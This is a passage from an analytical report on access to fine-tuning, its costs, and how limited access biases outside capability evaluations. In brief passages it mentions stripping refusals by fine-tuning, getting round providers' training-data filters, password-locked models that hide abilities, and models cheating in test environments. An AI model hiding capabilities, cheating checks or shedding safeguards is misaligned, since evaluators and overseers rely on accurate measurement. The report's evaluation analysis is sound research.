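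Claude is even harder to train. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) mentions Claude on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, as a remaining option for companies that want managed fine-tuning. In July, however, the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune on Bedrock was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its generation, and AWS may have withdrawn that option since. Fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku reveals very little about what Claude Fable 5.2 could do after the same training. Bedrock also offered fine-tuning for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, three older Nova language models, and seven of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

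A cloud provider may sell a closed model without letting customers train it. Google's cloud also sells xAI's Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but the new tuning options it announced between July and November were only for Gemini. Microsoft has sold fine-tuning of some OpenAI models through its Azure cloud on its own timetable, so OpenAI's closing dates may not apply there. Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models, and outsiders can train those whether or not Mistral sells a training service.

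### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023 with GPT-3.5. By April 2024, OpenAI counted thousands of organisations that had trained hundreds of thousands of models, and it predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models of their own. Two years later it announced that it would close the service in stages:

- On 7 May 2026, it barred organisations that had never run fine-tuning from starting.
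- On 2 July, it barred organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from creating new training jobs.
- On 14 October, it gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down in January.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting training jobs from the remaining customers.
- On 14 January 2027, the four models will shut down, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

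The last two dates are eight days apart, so a customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on 5 January can use it for nine days. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but customers can't fine-tune it, so they will have to get the same behaviour from a prompt.

In May, OpenAI said that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. GPT-4.1 had no retirement date then, and one user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, expected six months' notice. OpenAI gave three. This is puzzling, because its published policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it shuts down, and tells them to contact its sales team.

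This is also a problem for research, because from mid-January hardly anyone outside OpenAI will be able to rerun published experiments on fine-tuned GPT-4o.

The self-serve platform lacked OpenAI's newest models well before it began to close. According to the same thread, by May 2026 customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI never added GPT-5 or any later model, and Sawers reports that it won't add any during the wind-down. OpenAI had also scheduled o4-mini to shut down during 2026. By mid-November, o4-mini was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, so reinforcement fine-tuning on the platform has probably already ended.

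Large customers have also been able to train models with OpenAI's own researchers through its Custom Models programme, which produced Harvey's case-law model. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, spent several weeks fine-tuning GPT-4 with OpenAI for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported that the quality of conversation summaries improved by 35% and recognition of what customers wanted by 33%. OpenAI had met dozens of potential customers by April 2024, and said that those who did well with fully custom models often had millions of examples or billions of tokens of their own data.

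In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by OpenAI staff, Zi describes Agent RFT, a more recent offer to businesses that trains reasoning models while they use tools. OpenAI mentions neither of these programmes in its wind-down notice, which concerns the self-serve platform. They may well continue for selected companies, but that is unclear. A university group with 5,000 examples would be an unlikely candidate for either.

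### What customers control in a hosted service

Customers who qualify for a hosted service still get much less control than they would have over an open-weight model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes three training settings customers can change: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate. Google recommends leaving all three unchanged for the first run. Customers can't choose full fine-tuning for Gemini, change the loss function or see the model's activations.

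Reinforcement fine-tuning on Gemini 3.5 Flash allows more freedom because the customer designs the grader. According to Google Cloud, a grader can compare the answer with a reference, ask a Gemini model to apply a rubric, run the customer's Python code, or send the answer to a server the customer has set up. Customers can combine and weight up to 16 graders. A legal publisher could give 60% of the reward for citing the right statute, which simple matching can check, and 40% for the quality of the analysis, as rated by a model. Google suggests using a few dozen to a few hundred prompts.

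Google also lets customers start reinforcement learning from a model they have already tuned on examples. Greenblatt and colleagues used a similar sequence to recover hidden abilities. An outsider could try it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not on any Gemini 4 model.

Customers have to send their training data to the provider, so a hospital that isn't allowed to share patient records with an outside company can't train a model on them this way. The location of the training can also matter. Google runs supervised tuning of Gemini 3 models in both the US and the EU, but in June it offered reinforcement fine-tuning in only one US region, so a company whose data must stay in Europe could have used only the supervised method.

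Providers may also screen the data. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, it said it used automated moderation to detect unsafe examples in customers' training data. A filter strict enough to stop an attacker will probably also reject some legitimate data, such as a poison centre's case notes or a security company's malware samples. The filter is an even bigger obstacle for evaluators who want to measure dangerous capabilities, because the best training data for them are what it is meant to catch. They would need a special arrangement with the developer to get around it.

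OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also had terms of use that prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, which restricts distilling a closed model into an open one. Google also monitors requests for abuse and can take action against a customer's whole project. In November it began letting companies that resell its models label each end user's requests, so that one person's violations are less likely to get everyone cut off.

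The finished model stays on the provider's machines. Google deploys a tuned Gemini model to an address that the customer's software can call. Since November customers have been able to copy a tuned Gemini 3 model to Google's global region, but they can't download it and run it themselves. So the provider also decides how long the model stays available. In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a user asked what would happen to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Another user replied that there was no sign that the trainable version would be withdrawn. OpenAI announced the trainable version's shutdown that October.

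### Open-weight models and the services that train them

Providers can also stop hosting open-weight models, but customers can keep using the models. In July 2026 Google gave three months' notice that it would stop hosting 16 open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Customers could download the same weights and run them elsewhere, and anyone who had fine-tuned a copy could keep using it indefinitely.

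The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come mainly from Chinese developers. They include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5 series and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are smaller alternatives from American companies. OpenAI's wind-down will soon leave outsiders unable to train any of the models it sells through its self-serve platform, but they will still be able to train gpt-oss.

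Few users have enough hardware to train the largest of these models, but several companies will do the training or rent out the machines:

- AWS fine-tunes Llama models with up to 90 billion weights. The newest on its July list was Llama 3.3.
- Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service for models such as Llama 3.1. It offers full fine-tuning and distillation as well as LoRA, so customers have a wider choice of methods than they get for Gemini. Google also rents out clusters of machines, and *End-to-end guide*, a post on its forum, explains how to fine-tune Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights on one.
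- Thinking Machines, the company behind *LoRA Without Regret*, sells a service called Tinker. Customers write their own training procedure, and Tinker runs it on the company's hardware, using LoRA.
- Fireworks and Applied Compute train models for individual companies, as they did for Harvey.

The big cloud companies' simplest training services often cover older open models, so researchers who want to train something like Kimi K3 usually need a specialist provider or their own engineers. Either way, they can choose the loss, inspect the activations and, if the model's licence allows it, publish the trained weights. But their findings may not hold for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

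### The reason OpenAI gives

OpenAI told developers in an email that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because prompting is now cheaper and faster. In the email, which Sawers quotes, OpenAI also wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats.

Good evidence supports part of this argument. When small fine-tuned models beat prompted frontier models at sorting documents, much of what they had learned was to keep to a list of labels, and newer models are better at doing that from a prompt. The argument is weaker for customers who fine-tuned to cut costs, because a newer model still has to process long instructions with every request, however well it follows them. The job site Indeed, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write its recommendations, which let it shorten its prompts by 80% and go from sending under one million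 messages a month to roughly 20 million.

The claim about demand is hard to assess because OpenAI also decided which models customers could train. By May 2026, the only models available for training were from the spring of 2025. Many customers would have chosen to prompt a GPT-5 model over fine-tuning GPT-4.1, even if they would rather have fine-tuned GPT-5. Falling use of the service therefore doesn't show that few people wanted to train the newer models.

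Google expanded its tuning service during the same months. It moved supervised tuning of Gemini 3 models out of preview, let customers reserve capacity for tuned models, and then added 3.8 Flash. It presumably expects enough customers to make this worthwhile, though it may accept a smaller market than OpenAI would.

Some people outside OpenAI broadly share its view. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both providers and users, compared with good prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, thinks a few companies with their own training teams, such as the coding-tool maker Cursor, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the software around the model. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells some of that software and so benefits if companies see training as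 less important.

Most academic evaluators fit neither of Voss's groups. They have no training team, but they can't replace training with better software if they want to know what the model could do after training.

Sawers also seems to misread Jeremy Howard, a pioneer of fine-tuning, in suggesting that OpenAI has done what he recommended in 2023. Howard wanted people to replace the kind of fine-tuning most teams did with continued pre-training, which requires more access to a model than OpenAI ever gave its self-serve customers.

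Customers' complaints were mostly practical. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a user wrote that ending the service might save money but would weaken OpenAI's main appeal. On the longer thread, a customer with fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini models asked whether the money and computing time had been wasted. Another user complained that OpenAI's service no longer left room for experimenting with machine learning.

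### Other likely motives

OpenAI's wind-down notice does not mention the company's costs, trade secrets or misuse, and neither do the parts of the email that Sawers quotes. It is therefore an inference that any of these motives played a role.

Serving cost is the most plausible reason for the restrictions. One forum user guessed that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until it had computing power to spare, and the age of the trainable models supports this guess. If fine-tuned models are adapters on a shared base model, they are cheap to serve as long as the base model is busy with other requests. Google Cloud says its adapters reuse its existing serving infrastructure, and it charges 1.5 times the normal price for a tuned Gemini 3 model. OpenAI's fine-tuned models depend on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it would otherwise have less and less reason to keep running. It could have avoided this by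 offering fine-tuning on newer models, but it would then have had to build and maintain the service for each new generation.

OpenAI is also cutting back its developer platform more generally. It scheduled its tools for storing prompts, evaluating models and building agents to close on 30 November 2026. In an email that a user posted as *Deprecation notice*, it told customers it was retiring an earlier group of models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Fine-tuning may also have taken up engineers' time without bringing in enough money.

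Trade secrets are a convincing reason for a developer to keep its weights private, since a rival with a copy could run the model or study how it works. They are a much weaker reason to refuse hosted fine-tuning, in which the weights never leave the developer's machines. Customers might learn a little about how the model responds to training, but far less than they would from the weights. Refusing fine-tuning also doesn't prevent customers from collecting the model's answers to train a rival model, because they can do that without the fine-tuning service.

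Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, so every developer has a safety reason to limit who may train its most capable models and on what data. That could help explain why Google offers tuning for its Flash models but not for Gemini 4 Argon. Or Google may just need more time. It took eleven weeks to offer tuning for 3.8 Flash, and by then Argon had been generally available for only a little over five weeks.

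## What does it cost to train a model on one's own tasks, and who can pay?

At November 2026 prices for hosted training, fine-tuning an open-weight model on 10,000 examples costs between about $20 and $1,500 in computing, which most university groups and small firms can afford. Reinforcement fine-tuning can easily cost 15 or 20 times as much, and paying experts to write tasks may cost far more than either kind of training. Ordinary customers can't train GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 at any price.

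### A supervised run

Most hosted services charge for supervised fine-tuning by the token. Together AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, explains its rule in Together AI's *Pricing*: multiply the tokens in the training set by the number of passes, then add the tokens used to check the model along the way. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 examples of 1,500 tokens each, counting both the notes and the finished report, and trains for three passes:

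10,000 × 1,500 × 3 = 45 million tokens

Checking the model ten times on 300 other examples would add 4.5 million tokens, which the table leaves out. The table's open-weight prices come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and from Fireworks AI, and its GPT-4.1 price comes from OpenAI's November price list. The GPT-4 price, from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, dates from 2024 and is included for comparison.

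| Model | Seller | Price per million training tokens | Cost of 45 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (8 billion weights) | Thinking Machines | $0.44 | $19.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) | Thinking Machines | $0.737 | $33 |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | Thinking Machines | $4.84 | $218 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $1,440 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Fireworks AI | $32.55 | $1,465 |
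| GPT-4.1 (existing customers only) | OpenAI | $25.00 | $1,125 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | OpenAI | $90.00 | $4,050 |

Kimi K2.6 has 125 times as many weights as Qwen3 8B but costs only 11 times as much to train. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and Thinking Machines prices such models by the weights in use. Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its 27 billion weights for every token, and at $4.10 per million tokens it costs nearly as much to train as Kimi K2.6.

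The hospital's bill could still be well above these figures. Long documents cost more per token. For Kimi K2.6, Thinking Machines charges $4.84 per million tokens for examples of up to about 32,000 tokens and $15.40 for examples of up to about 128,000. A law firm with 1,000 case files of 60,000 tokens each would pay about $2,800 for three passes. Together AI normally packs short examples together, but a customer who switches this off pays for every example as if it had the maximum length. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the hospital would pay for 240 million tokens instead of 45 million. Most projects also need several runs to find good settings. Ten runs would cost $198 on Qwen3 8B and $14,400 on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

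### Memory and the price of hardware

Customers who want to run the training themselves need enough memory to hold the whole model, including the weights it doesn't use for a given token. A common recipe for full fine-tuning stores five numbers for every weight. The weight and its gradient, which indicates how the weight should change, take 2 bytes each. A more precise copy of the weight takes 4 bytes, and two running averages based on past gradients take 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per weight, so for one trillion weights:

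10¹² × 16 bytes = 16 TB
16 TB ÷ 80 GB = 200 accelerators

An accelerator is a processor built for the calculations used in training, such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Training all trillion weights would need more than 200 accelerators, because 200 would leave no room for the activations. With LoRA, the trillion weights stay frozen and need only 2 bytes each, or 2 TB in total. That would fill 25 accelerators, not counting the activations and the adapter. An adapter 0.4% the size of the model would need another 64 GB.

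Fireworks AI rents out H100s at $8 an hour, so 25 would cost $200 an hour and 200 would cost $1,600. Newer chips can cost less for the same amount of memory. A B300 has 288 GB of memory and costs $15 an hour, so 56 of them could hold the 16 TB for $840 an hour.

Engineers can reduce these requirements considerably. According to Applied Compute, its training of Kimi K3 used about 14 bytes of memory per weight, but only the 2-byte weights were on the accelerators. The rest was in the host computers' ordinary memory. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running models, stored Kimi K3's weights in a 4-bit format while training an adapter on the model. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 TB, less than one trillion weights take up at 16 bits. In a 12-hour reinforcement run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 43.3%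 to 76.7%.

Other projects need far more than the minimum number of accelerators. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* reports that Mind Lab used 64 H800s to train the 1.04-trillion-weight Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning with LoRA. The frozen weights alone would have fitted on 26 H800s. Renting 64 H100s from Fireworks AI would cost $512 an hour.

The 25 accelerators are needed mainly to hold the model, because the calculation is short. LoRA training takes roughly four arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so the hospital's run on Kimi K2.6 takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 working at 40% of its rated speed could do that in about four hours if the model fitted on it. A hosted service can keep the model loaded and share it among many customers, which helps explain how Thinking Machines can charge $218 for the whole run, about the price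 of renting 25 H100s for an hour. Thinking Machines announced the end of the waiting list for Tinker, its hosted service, and let anyone train Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-weight model, but it retired that model in June 2026.

Confidential data can rule out such a service. A hospital that has to keep its records in the building could still train Qwen3 8B on one or two accelerators, since the frozen weights in LoRA take 16 GB of memory and full fine-tuning takes 128 GB. To train Kimi K2.6, it would need at least four servers with eight accelerators each, even with LoRA.

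Companies that can use outside services but want more control have other options. Snowflake, a data company, sells hosted full fine-tuning of open models but keeps the data and trained weights in its own managed environment. Crusoe, a cloud company, offers only LoRA in its hosted service but lets customers download the result, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*.

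### A reinforcement run

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a separate cost estimate because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which generating attempts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own tests, which had shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that it took at least half the training time for a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on four accelerators.

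Some of that time is spent waiting, because in the simplest setup the weights can't change until the slowest attempt in the batch finishes. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models for Cantonese, one with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. The main reinforcement stage used 1,697 accelerator-hours, plus 775 for failed runs, while continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training together used 327. At $8 an hour, the reinforcement stage and its failures would cost about $19,800, and the rest about $2,600.

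Suppose a researcher uses a hosted service to train a model on 1,000 tasks, going through the set ten times, and the model attempts each task ten times per pass. That makes 100,000 attempts, or 400 million tokens if an attempt averages 4,000 tokens. Thinking Machines charges once for generating those tokens and again for training on them.

| Model | Generating attempts | Training on them | Total | Supervised run, for comparison |
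|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | $240 | $176 | $416 | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $2,196 | $1,936 | $4,132 | $218 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10,000 | $12,800 | $22,800 | $1,440 |

Reading the prompts would add a little to the cost. Generation makes up only about half of the bill here, partly because the customer pays for tokens, not for idle machines. But training is charged on the same 400 million tokens, so the number and length of the attempts determine nearly the whole cost.

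Hard tasks waste more of this money. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, all ten attempts will fail on about 90% of the tasks, and the model learns nothing from those tasks. At a success rate of 20%, all ten fail on only 11%.

Grading the attempts costs extra. Suppose another model grades each attempt by reading 5,000 tokens, including the grading criteria, and writing 500. At OpenAI's standard prices, 100,000 gradings would cost about $7,500 with GPT-6 Astra and $75 with GPT-6 Luna. Grading with Astra would cost more than the whole training run on Kimi K2.6, but using Luna could cost more in the end if it grades badly.

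Software tasks need an isolated computer where the model can run its code. OpenAI charges $0.12 for 20 minutes in a hosted container with 4 GB of memory, so 100,000 five-minute sessions would cost about $3,000 at that rate. That price doesn't cover the work needed to build the environment and check that the model can't cheat in it.

OpenAI used to charge for reinforcement fine-tuning by training time, at $100 per hour for o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. It billed model graders separately, so a four-hour run cost $400 before grading. In July 2026, OpenAI still offered customers who shared their data a 50% discount on using the trained model, but not on training it.

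### Staff and serving

Staff can easily cost more than computing. At an assumed but plausible salary cost of $150,000 a year, an engineer's month of preparing data and reading outputs costs $12,500, as much as 57 supervised runs on Kimi K2.6. Hosted services save some of this time. In a testimonial for Snowflake, researchers at OpenHands, which makes coding agents, wrote that they used to spend days to weeks managing and debugging their own cluster.

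Serving the trained model can also cost more than training it. Fireworks AI charges $5,760 for a 30-day month to run a tuned eight-billion-parameter model around the clock on one H100. If a company's requests average 1,500 tokens and the answers 200, the same amount would buy 23 million requests to GPT-6 Luna. Dedicated hosting therefore makes sense only if the service is busy or the tuned model is clearly better. This supports OpenAI's argument that prompting has become the cheaper option for many customers.

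Running a trained model costs an evaluator much less, because the model only has to run for the length of a test. At Thinking Machines' prices, generating 1,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each with Kimi K2.6 would cost about $22. Evaluators who rent dedicated hardware may keep paying after they stop using it, depending on the provider. Fireworks AI shuts down idle models after an hour by default, while Together AI keeps charging until the customer stops or deletes the service.

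### The shortage of good tasks

In specialised fields, the training examples may be the largest expense. In a hypothetical case where an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to write each example, 10,000 examples would cost $250,000, over a thousand times the cost of training Kimi K2.6 on them. The hospital avoids this expense because its radiologists had to write the reports anyway. Distillation, in which another model writes the examples, is much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol could write 15 million tokens of examples for about $150, if OpenAI's terms allow that use.

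Difficult tasks are even scarcer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Few people can write such problems, and even measuring how well humans do on them costs money. Epoch AI offered each participant in its 4.5-hour *FrontierMath competition* $150, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool for the top performers.

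Contracts can restrict what people may do with tasks they wrote. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's sponsorship. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and the two had an agreement on who could access and own the data.

A task that has been used for training can't also test the result, so someone with 200 expert tasks has to divide them, which makes the test less precise. For a score p on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

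1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 50%, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points with 200 tasks and 9.8 with 100. If 200 tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true score from about 40% to 60%. Comparing the model before and after training is harder still. If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 tasks, the margin on the difference would be 13.9 points. Testing both versions on the same 100 tasks usually narrows this, since many tasks are hard for both, but a real gain of five points would still be easy to miss.

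Because training is cheap, researchers can get some of this precision back with *cross-validation*. They divide the 200 tasks into five groups of 40 and train five copies of the model, each on 160 tasks, then test each copy on the 40 it has not seen. Every task now counts towards the score, so the margin of error returns to roughly seven points, though the score is an average over five slightly different models. With 1,500 tokens per task and three passes over the training data, all five runs on Kimi K2.6 would cost about $17.

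An evaluator who only wants to elicit an ability may need to set aside just a handful of tasks for training. One demonstration was often enough for the password-locked models. A frontier model might need far more, and the evaluator can't know in advance whether it will.

### The cost of elicitation without training

Getting a model's best performance can be expensive even without training it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the four other models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

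Epoch AI then retried the same problems with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. This raised the number of solved problems to five and total spending to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Nearly all of the money went to failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists 14 successful attempts, which cost between $47 and $1,384 each and $4,566 together, about 2% of the total. Another 172 attempts, at 56 problems, ran to completion without solving any of them. An evaluator has to pay for all of these attempts because nobody knows beforehand which problems the model can solve.

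The $300 limit and the single attempt both affected the score. During the benchmark run, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős first posed in 1931, but the disproof cost $405, so it did not count. Astra solved two other problems in only one of three attempts, so it would probably have missed them with a single attempt.

The $20,000 figure understates the computing used in the benchmark run, which came to about $37,000. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of a cheaper model, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really used $545 to $572. At the intended limit, 68 attempts would have cost roughly $20,000. Adamczewski and Bloom did apply the $300 limit correctly when they counted solutions. They caution that the extra attempts were not systematic, so the results can't be used to predict how many more problems another $100,000 would solve.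 Some of the cost came from writing proofs in Lean, which can take much more work than finding the argument.

### Who can pay

For $220,000, a researcher could instead do about 53 reinforcement runs of the size estimated above on Kimi K2.6, or nine on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so $220,000 is around a thousandth of that or less. Developers can easily afford it, and they don't have to pay list prices to run their own models.

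Government institutes can afford it too. The UK government gave AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023. That would cover several hundred projects the size of Epoch AI's, although it also had to pay for staff and the Taskforce's other work.

Non-profits often depend on project grants, which can be much smaller. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to Epoch AI for measuring human performance on FrontierMath and checking that the tests fully captured what models could do. Epoch AI has other sources of money, but this grant would have covered less than a third of the spending on the Erdős problems. It would have paid for about 16 reinforcement runs on Kimi K2.6, with nothing left for staff or data.

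University groups can apply for free credits and for time on public computers. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough for three attempts at an Erdős problem at the intended limit. Public computers can provide far more. Isambard-AI, a UK national supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with 96 GB of fast memory each. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model would need the memory of 167 chips, about 3% of the machine. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers computing time and credits. However, research groups have to compete for time on these machines, and they need someone who can run a training job across many chips.

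A small firm with its own records and one narrow task may be better placed than a university to train its own model. It already has the data and may need only a small model, so its largest ongoing cost could well be running the model. Some start-ups train on a much larger scale. ResolveAI, which builds agents that investigate software failures, told Snowflake that its training jobs use hundreds to over a thousand accelerators. A thousand H100s would cost $8,000 an hour at Fireworks AI's price.

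### What customers cannot buy

Anyone who can pay for computing, examples, graders and engineers can train an open-weight model on their own tasks. The main obstacle to training a closed-weight model such as Astra is getting permission, and access to a public supercomputer does not help with that.

OpenAI sells its own specialised models, and its November price list includes GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6 Rosalind for the life sciences, and GPT-6 Astra Law. Per token, Astra Law costs the same as Astra, Rosalind costs 1.5 times as much, and Cyber costs twice as much. OpenAI sells Rosalind and Cyber through "trusted access" programmes. A law firm can pay to use Astra Law, but the list has no price for training it on the firm's own files.

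Developers also have models they don't sell. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The Next Web reported that the proofs came from a model OpenAI had not released. Epoch AI tested Astra before its release, but outsiders get such early access only if the developer agrees.

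## How does limited access change the capabilities outsiders measure?

Limited access usually makes a model look less capable than it is. An outsider's score may be too low because the setup was too weak to bring out the model's ability, or because the model refused to answer and the evaluator counted the refusal as a failure. If the evaluator ran only a few tests, the score may also be too high or too low by chance. Running more tests reduces this random error but does not correct for a weak setup or for refusals counted as failures.

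### Sampling error, elicitation error and refusals

*Sampling error* comes from testing a limited number of tasks and attempts. *Elicitation error* comes from the setup, such as a poor prompt or a lack of training. Together they make up the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the best score the model could reach:

measured score − best score = (measured score − long-run score of this setup) + (long-run score of this setup − best score)

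The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The second is the elicitation error, which doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

In this invented example, a developer will add safeguards if its model can solve at least 50% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The model solves 38% on average with the best prompt anyone has found, and 55% after fine-tuning. One team of evaluators can only prompt the model, and another can fine-tune it. The table shows the range in which 95% of each team's measured scores would fall.

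| Number of tasks | Team that can only prompt | Team that can train |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.5% to 47.5% | 45.2% to 64.8% |
| 1,000 | 35.0% to 41.0% | 51.9% to 58.1% |
| 10,000 | 37.0% to 39.0% | 54.0% to 56.0% |

With 100 tasks, the team that can only prompt will already conclude that the model is below the threshold. With 10,000, it will be almost certain of this, while the other team will be almost certain that the model is above the threshold. Each team has measured its own setup accurately. But if the developer is worried about people who can train the model, the extra tasks have made the first team more confident in the wrong answer.

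In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a *50% time horizon* of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, mostly because of uncertainty about the choice of tasks. When METR used OpenAI's own Codex scaffold instead of its usual one, the estimate fell to under an hour, below that interval. The comparison is rough because METR did not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. Still, an evaluator who had only the Codex scaffold would have published a much lower figure, and readers could not have seen from the statistics that a different scaffold might raise it.

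Refusals need separate treatment because they don't show whether the model could have done the task. Suppose the prompted model in the invented example refused 25% of the tasks, failed 37% and solved 38%. It then solved 51% of the tasks it attempted, which is just over the threshold. Without refusals, it would have scored between 38%, if it failed every refused task, and 63%, if it solved them all. The refused tasks may be harder than the rest, so 51% is not a safe estimate of that score. The best way to find out is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Access to the model's private reasoning also helps, because Charnock and colleagues say it can distinguish a refusal from a real limit. Seeing the reasoning matters most when a model gives a vague answer instead of openly declining.

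Ordinary customers can run into all of these problems at once. Charnock and colleagues note that the safeguards on a released product can hide the model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can prevent an evaluator from getting statistically significant results. Access to token probabilities would reduce the sampling error, because an evaluator could read off the probability of each answer to a multiple-choice question instead of asking the question fifty times. But those probabilities would still be for the model without further training.

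### Older models in academic papers

Many academic papers underestimate current AI for a simpler reason: they test old models. *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, measured how far behind these papers are. It searched an academic database for language model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 results, 18,574 tested a named model on applied work, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. A DeepSeek model sorted the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, and two people coded a sample by hand to check the model's sorting.

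The audit compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. It defined a paper's gap as the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing minus the score of the best model in the paper. The median gap across the 12,668 papers with enough data was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9-point lead of Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median paper was about ten months behind. The gap widened by about four points a year. In early 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

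The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the rest, the audit assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. Assuming no delay between testing and publication raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Researchers who report the date may be more careful about choosing a current model, so the true figure for all papers could be higher. Some gap was almost inevitable, since hardly any paper could test a model better than the best one available.

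Papers were also vague about how they had tested the models:

| What the paper disclosed | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Tool use, in the full text | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 1.2% |

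Papers rarely mentioned scaffolds either. None of the 705 education papers in this part of the audit disclosed every relevant setting. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may be unable to find out that the researchers tested a cheap model with its reasoning off.

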